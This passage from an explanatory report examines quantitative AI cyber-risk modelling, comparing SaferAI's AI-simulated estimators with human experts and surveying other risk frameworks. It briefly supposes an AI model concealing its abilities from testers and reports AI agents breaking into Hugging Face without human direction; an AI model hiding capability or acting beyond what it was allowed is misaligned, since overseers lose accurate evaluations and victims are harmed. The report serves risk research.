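SaferAI asked its AI estimators, specialists simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same questions as the experts. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities (the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage they do), where the AI estimates were up to 70 per cent lower.

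Such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the AI estimates of three quantities were each 54 per cent below the experts', their product would be about a tenth of the experts'. In some cases, the experts' estimate of how far AI would raise the risk was indeed more than ten times the AI estimate. Only this scenario had human estimates for comparison, so the estimates for the other eight could be too low for the same reason, as SaferAI acknowledges.

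The experts' estimates may equally have been too high. The average of their distribution lay above its middle half, which happens when some very large values pull the average up. If seven experts expected the risk to double and two expected it to rise fiftyfold, the average would be an almost 13-fold rise, although most expected far less.

Murray and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the benchmark Cybench. The AI estimators reasonably doubted that success on it would help criminals much, because it consists entirely of capture-the-flag exercises. The human experts also disagreed among themselves about how many new gangs AI would bring in. Some pointed out that LockBit, a well-known ransomware service, asked the gangs it worked with for a deposit of one bitcoin. Better code wouldn't give a new gang the money for that deposit or the trust of other criminals.

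Both the experts and the AI estimators made obvious mistakes. One expert estimated a value with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. The AI estimators sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had specified that it could also solve all the easier ones.

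Murray and colleagues tested whether the AI estimators gave similar answers when they used a different benchmark that measures similar skills. The answers stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimators are consistent, but their answers could still all be too high or too low by a similar amount.

In a more demanding test, described in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), five AI models estimate how often AI agents succeed at the tasks in three cyber security benchmarks, for which the true success rates are known. The researchers compare these estimates with simple rules, such as always guessing the average, because an estimator that can't beat the average adds nothing. They also compare AI estimates with those of human expert panels, including one on sea-level rise. This is a better check than consistency, but it only covers how well AI systems do on tests. Nobody knows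 how many criminals a new model would tempt, so even an excellent result would leave that part of the method untested.

For now, the main safeguard is human review. One expert checked whether all the values produced by SaferAI's AI estimators looked plausible. Planting errors would be a simple way to test such a reviewer. If someone secretly changed three of 12 estimates and the reviewer picked out exactly those three, the reviewer could evidently spot some errors, because the chance of guessing all three is one in 220. But a reviewer who catches only 37 per cent of errors would still find all three about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Planted errors may also be easier to see than real ones, and a reviewer who shares the estimators' mistaken belief will not notice it. SaferAI has a related worry about its baselines: experts who receive a finished model may be drawn towards the numbers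 already in it.

### When an estimate falls

In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by the most capable states, the AI estimators put the risk lower when attackers used AI. This is the clearest sign of a problem with their estimates. SaferAI attributes it to the estimators' assumption that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and to their ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's. In the espionage model, all four main terms fell, and because the terms are multiplied together, small falls in each produce a large fall in total risk.

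The same effect lowered individual terms in at least three of the seven scenarios where the total rose, including data theft with bought passwords, and may have hidden part of the increase there. A rise in the expected direction can therefore still be distorted. A fairer comparison would have the same estimators also supply the baseline, so that any tendency to give narrow ranges affected both estimates.

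### Errors that enter before anyone estimates

SaferAI has to turn a model's test results into a single level of ability before it can look up the corresponding risk. For BountyBench, it used AI to help rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system it knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve those 14.

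The estimators then assumed that the AI could solve all 14 tasks, including 12 it had failed, and ignored three harder ones it had solved. SaferAI calls the procedure imperfect. It also notes that the published results were out of date, which probably made the AI of October 2025 look weaker than it was.

Some errors affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model conceals it, all nine estimates will be too low, and adding more scenarios won't correct them. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty, if properly accounted for, would outweigh every other uncertainty in their risk model.

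Other simplifications push the estimates up. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, which is reasonable for open-weight models but less so for a closely guarded one. It also assumes that firms add no new defences in response. That might hold for a few months, if attackers adopt AI faster than defenders, but it becomes less plausible over several years.

Rare, very large losses have the opposite effect, making estimates too low. SaferAI asks estimators how uncertain they are about the average damage, and people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they think about an average. If a typical ransomware attack costs $0.5 million, but one in 1,000 spreads to the victim's customers and costs $2 billion, the true average is about $2.5 million, five times the typical figure. With 128 successful attacks a year, as in the earlier ransomware calculation, about 88 per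 cent of years would have no such loss, so even a careful estimator working from last year's records would probably miss them. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these losses separately. There is no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to cancel out.

### Comparing predictions with events

People can at least notice when an estimate of frequent crime is wrong. If a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage, for example, and consistently compiled yearly loss figures showed no change, Murray and colleagues would count this as significant evidence against the model. One of their own models implies that once AI can solve every BountyBench task, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks, enough for companies that track such gangs to see the increase.

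The prediction depends on which AI the gangs use, and outsiders rarely know this. AI and crime are also changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues suggest recording the abilities of the best open and closed models separately over time, because criminals use them in different ways, but researchers would still have to rule out other causes.

LockBit's history shows how large those causes can be. Police disrupted the ransomware service in February 2024. According to figures SaferAI collected, the number of ransomware groups listing victims afterwards rose from 43 to 68, while the average payment to LockBit's partner gangs fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. An analyst who didn't know about the police operation might attribute the 58 per cent rise in groups to AI.

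Official loss figures have the same weakness. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose by about a third between 2023 and 2024, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion, although the number of complaints fell slightly. SaferAI bases its baselines on records from roughly this period and assumes that AI made little difference to attackers then. If that is right, losses can rise by a third in a year without much help from AI, and a similar rise later would be little evidence of AI's effect. The FBI's ransomware figures are even harder to use. Reported losses fell from about $60 million to about $12 million over the same year, while complaints rose. These figures largely exclude lost business and recovery costs, which make up most of the damage in SaferAI's model.

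#### Quantity or quality?

SaferAI's models suggest that AI increases both the quantity and the quality of attacks. Quantity is the number of actors times the attempts each makes, and quality is the chance that an attack succeeds. The chance of success rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Quantity rose most for email fraud and for data theft with bought passwords, but in the data-theft scenario the chance of success did not improve.

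Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this. Anthropic's cases of one person or a small group attacking dozens of organisations suggest greater quantity. The activist who got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, and the group with two undergraduates that found previously unknown flaws in a security product, suggest greater quality. But these cases can't show which effect is larger, because none includes a record of what the same people achieved without AI.

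Success rates can also mislead if AI attracts beginners. Imagine that skilled gangs make 1,000 attacks a year and succeed in 10 per cent of them. AI raises their rate to 12 per cent and brings in beginners who make 4,000 attacks and succeed in 1 per cent. Successful attacks rise from 100 to 160, but the overall success rate falls from 10 to 3.2 per cent. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that AI had made attacks more common but less likely to succeed, even though the skilled gangs now succeed more often. Avoiding this mistake requires success rates for each type of attacker, but victims seldom know who attacked them, let alone who tried and failed.

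### Why a quiet year proves little about catastrophes

For rare catastrophes, even perfect records would not settle which risk estimate is right. Righetti's simulation put the yearly risk of a deliberately caused epidemic at 0.15 per cent without AI and 1.05 per cent with AI that had reached both of his thresholds. A year without an epidemic is almost equally likely under either figure, so it would take about 330 consecutive years without one for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by seven to one, but the harm would already have been done, and investigators might never learn whether AI had helped. AI and public health would also have changed long before the record was useful.

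Analysts can test parts of such a model instead. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before researchers run trials of how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, predictions made beforehand revealed that forecasters had overestimated how well both groups would do. But a trial of separate tasks doesn't test the actors' motives. It also can't show whether an attacker who completes one step is unusually likely to complete the next, and getting this wrong can distort the total even if every average is right.

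Another check is to have independent groups estimate the same thing. Murray and colleagues use this method but recognise that two groups can agree and both be wrong. This is more likely when both have read the same few papers.

### The case for numbers anyway

These problems don't make a verbal description safer than a numerical estimate. If an analyst writes that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware losses, almost any outcome will fit. Two experts can agree with the sentence while one expects a 20 per cent rise and the other a tenfold one. Once they give numbers for each part, they can see whether they disagree about how many gangs there are, how often an attack works or how much it costs, and then look for evidence. SaferAI's comparison of human and AI estimates located the disagreement in this way and showed that the quantities, rather than the probabilities, needed more research.

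Publishing numbers also lets outsiders find mistakes that would be hidden in a report that only called the risk "high". SaferAI's baseline for small firms cites an average ransom payment of $330,000 and an average demand of $109,000 for companies of a similar size. Victims don't usually pay more than the criminals demand, so the figures may have been swapped or may be different kinds of average. The report also gives the difficulty rank of one BountyBench task as 13 in the text but 16 in a table. If the table is right, the task is above the cut-off of 14 described earlier, and the human estimates for the AI of October 2025 describe a somewhat stronger system.

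People may use the numbers for more than they can support. A minister who hears that a model poses $23.1 million of yearly risk may remember the figure and forget the range. At present, SaferAI's models are more useful for choosing what to study or defend first. Even that requires some care, because an error that affects only some scenarios will also change their order.

### Other ways to divide up a risk

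Better estimates would not help with a danger that the model leaves out. Murray's six parts are one way to divide up a risk, and comparing them with other lists shows which dangers are easy to overlook when using them.

People who study natural disasters usually divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, apply this division to AI. In their main example, a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the people and buildings it would affect, and vulnerability is how badly they would suffer, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. If any of these three is missing, there is no risk. Some writers add capacity, the resources a community has for coping, though most treat it as part of vulnerability.

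Each component has a different remedy. Nobody can stop an eruption, but a government can forbid building near the volcano or prepare an evacuation. If the hazard is a technology, a government may be able to remove it, as several countries did by banning asbestos. Age limits on social networks are meant to reduce exposure, and spam filters reduce vulnerability.

Exposure is the most useful addition to Murray's list. His "recipients of harm" covers who might suffer but not how many people a system reaches. Zanotti and colleagues point out that even a minimal hazard can mean a high risk when exposure is high. A medical chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 will give 100 a day if people ask it ten million questions a day, while one that gives a dangerous answer in every 1,000 will give only one a day if people ask it 1,000 questions a day. But the three components fit natural hazards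 such as volcanoes, which have no motives, and provide no obvious place for an attacker's incentives or resources, so they suit accidents better than misuse.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method companies use to quantify cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues call it the most mature earlier attempt to do so. It divides risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be, with a probability distribution for each. In the earlier ransomware calculation, ten groups making 200 attempts each would become 2,000 threat events a year, which gives the same $102 million when multiplied by a vulnerability of 0.064 and a loss of $0.8 million.

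Combining groups and attempts into one figure is convenient for a firm that only wants to know how often it will face an attack. But the combined figure can't show whether an AI model brings in new gangs or helps existing ones work faster, and the two call for different responses. Jackson and colleagues add that some FAIR-style models treat their factors as independent or only weakly related, and that FAIR has no way to trace how a particular AI ability opens a route of attack.

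"Vulnerability" means something different in each method. In FAIR, it is the chance that an attempt leads to a loss. For Zanotti and colleagues, it is how easily the exposed people or assets come to harm. The Delphi study of 272 experts used a definition that also includes exposure. Comparing vulnerability scores from different sources therefore requires checking which meaning each source uses.

Chin offers seven dimensions for describing a risk, which don't produce an estimate:

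- Intent: whether someone means to do harm.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- Entity: whether people, AI systems or both together cause the harm.
- Polarity: whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting.
- Linearity: whether events follow a simple chain or involve feedback and cascades.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spreads to others.
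- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

He attaches precautions to many of these. For example, he recommends checks on customers for intentional misuse, and a map of how agents affect one another for risks from interacting agents. The dimensions work well as warnings, because an analyst who finds that a risk is non-linear or second-order knows that a simple chain of events will describe it badly.

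Sorting risks this way still takes judgement. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as having "internalized" reach, which he defines as consequences that mostly stay with those directly involved. That is hard to accept for a pathogen that spreads to people who had no part in its release.

| List | What it adds to Murray's six parts | What it omits or hides |
|---|---|---|
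| Hazard, exposure, vulnerability | How many people or assets a danger can reach, and how easily they come to harm | Attackers' incentives and resources |
| FAIR | An established way to calculate a firm's losses | The separate effects of new attackers and more attempts, and the route from AI ability to attack |
| Chin's seven dimensions | Feedback, interacting agents, harm to outsiders and delayed effects | Any estimate of likelihood or severity |

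### Harms with no single event

Murray's parts, exposure and FAIR all work best when something happens at a definite time, such as a break-in or an infection. Some of the harms people fear most from AI would build up gradually. If 1,000 firms each used AI to cut their hiring of junior staff by 5 per cent a year, after ten years they would be hiring about 40 per cent fewer than at the start. Each firm would have made an ordinary business decision that may have lowered its prices, and none would have attacked anyone.

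An analyst could still fill in the six parts. The hazard is AI that can do junior staff's work, the actors are employers, and their incentive is lower wage costs. Controls might include retraining or unemployment benefits, and the people harmed are those who can't find a first job. But the analyst can't multiply these into an estimate, because there is no meaningful number of attempts, chance of success or loss per success. The useful quantities are how fast hiring falls, how many new jobs appear elsewhere, and what would have happened without AI.

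Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method is valid for job losses or biased decisions. Jackson and colleagues leave both subjects out of their research agenda, though they think some of the methodological questions may carry over. Limiting the scope is a fair way to keep a project manageable, but it becomes a problem if a government assumes the resulting estimates cover everything AI might do.

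Delayed consequences make the omission more serious. Chin's example is mass unemployment that leads to political instability and the breakdown of society. An analyst might notice the eventual riots and model them as an event, but by then the easiest chances to prevent them would have passed.

Power can become concentrated in the same way, and feedback can speed up the process. A company with more customers earns more money, builds better models and attracts still more customers. If its market share grows by a tenth each year, it will rise from 40 to 64 per cent in five years, yet each year's growth will look like normal commercial success. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance that centralisation of power would lead to catastrophe within five years at 18 per cent, higher than for competition between developers. A method that covers only sudden events would leave out one of the risks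 that worried them most.

Analysts can build scenarios around a moment when accumulated power does its damage, such as a government using AI surveillance to cancel an election. These scenarios would help a country prepare for that moment, but would cover little of the years of contracts and mergers that made it possible. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how people, organisations and machines control one another and where that control can fail. These methods might reveal that a regulator depends on a company for its information, even if nothing has yet gone wrong. But they identify weaknesses without giving their probability, so the results would be hard to compare with a dollar figure for ransomware.

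### Combinations with no history

Another gap is events that would be sudden enough but have never happened. Murray and colleagues admit that their preference for scenarios with a record of past attacks biases the selection towards familiar crimes. They say their method could miss combinations such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-written worms.

Multiplying current numbers by an uplift factor also fails for new kinds of attack. SaferAI's example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody does this today, the numbers of actors and attempts are zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. The analyst has to estimate the new numbers without a baseline.

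In December 2025, Murray and colleagues justified their focus by arguing that novel scenarios would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any person directing them to. The attack methods were fairly familiar, but none of the nine models included this kind of actor. The assumption may still hold for financial losses, since the breach caused no known loss on the scale of a year's ransomware, but it looks less reliable as a guide to which scenarios a developer should study.

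### What specialists still dispute

Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and their own later analysis to identify open questions in the field. They judge that no current framework can handle the number of variables, and the interactions among them, that a full account of AI risk would need. The open questions are how to structure models, how much each model should cover and in what detail, how to gather evidence and expert judgement, how to test and update the results, and who should be responsible for all this.

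A detailed model of one type of ransomware attack is easier to check than a broader one, but dozens of such models would still not add up to a total for cyber crime. Adding them up could also count some losses twice. For example, SaferAI's model of criminals who sell access to company networks includes the damage from later ransomware attacks, some of which a separate ransomware model might also include. A broader model avoids the overlap, but experts then have to estimate the average over very different attacks.

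Researchers also disagree about what a risk model is for. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and another that uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds, and treat their strengths as complementary. The first better suits someone deciding which defence to buy, while the second suits a regulator deciding when a developer must stop.

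Some people doubt that estimates should decide the most serious cases at all. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, on the view that some risks are intolerable however well anyone manages them. A similar approach to AI would set "red lines" that developers may not cross, whatever the estimated probability of harm. This is attractive when estimates for the same risk differ by a factor of ten or more. But someone still has to define the lines and decide whether a model has crossed them. Most dangerous abilities also have peaceful uses, so banning an ability would sacrifice more benefits than banning a weapon.

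Ziosi and colleagues find that the pace of change has kept a stable scientific consensus from forming. They distinguish three kinds of problem: those that need more research, those where AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. Better data would help with the first kind, but it would not make companies publish their assumptions or provide the money to revise a risk model after each new release. Jackson and colleagues therefore call for independent evaluation, disclosure with different levels of access, and institutions that can maintain the models over time. SaferAI's study shows why maintenance matters, since the two rounds of human estimates for a single scenario took weeks or months, and the AI it describes as the best available dates from October 2025.
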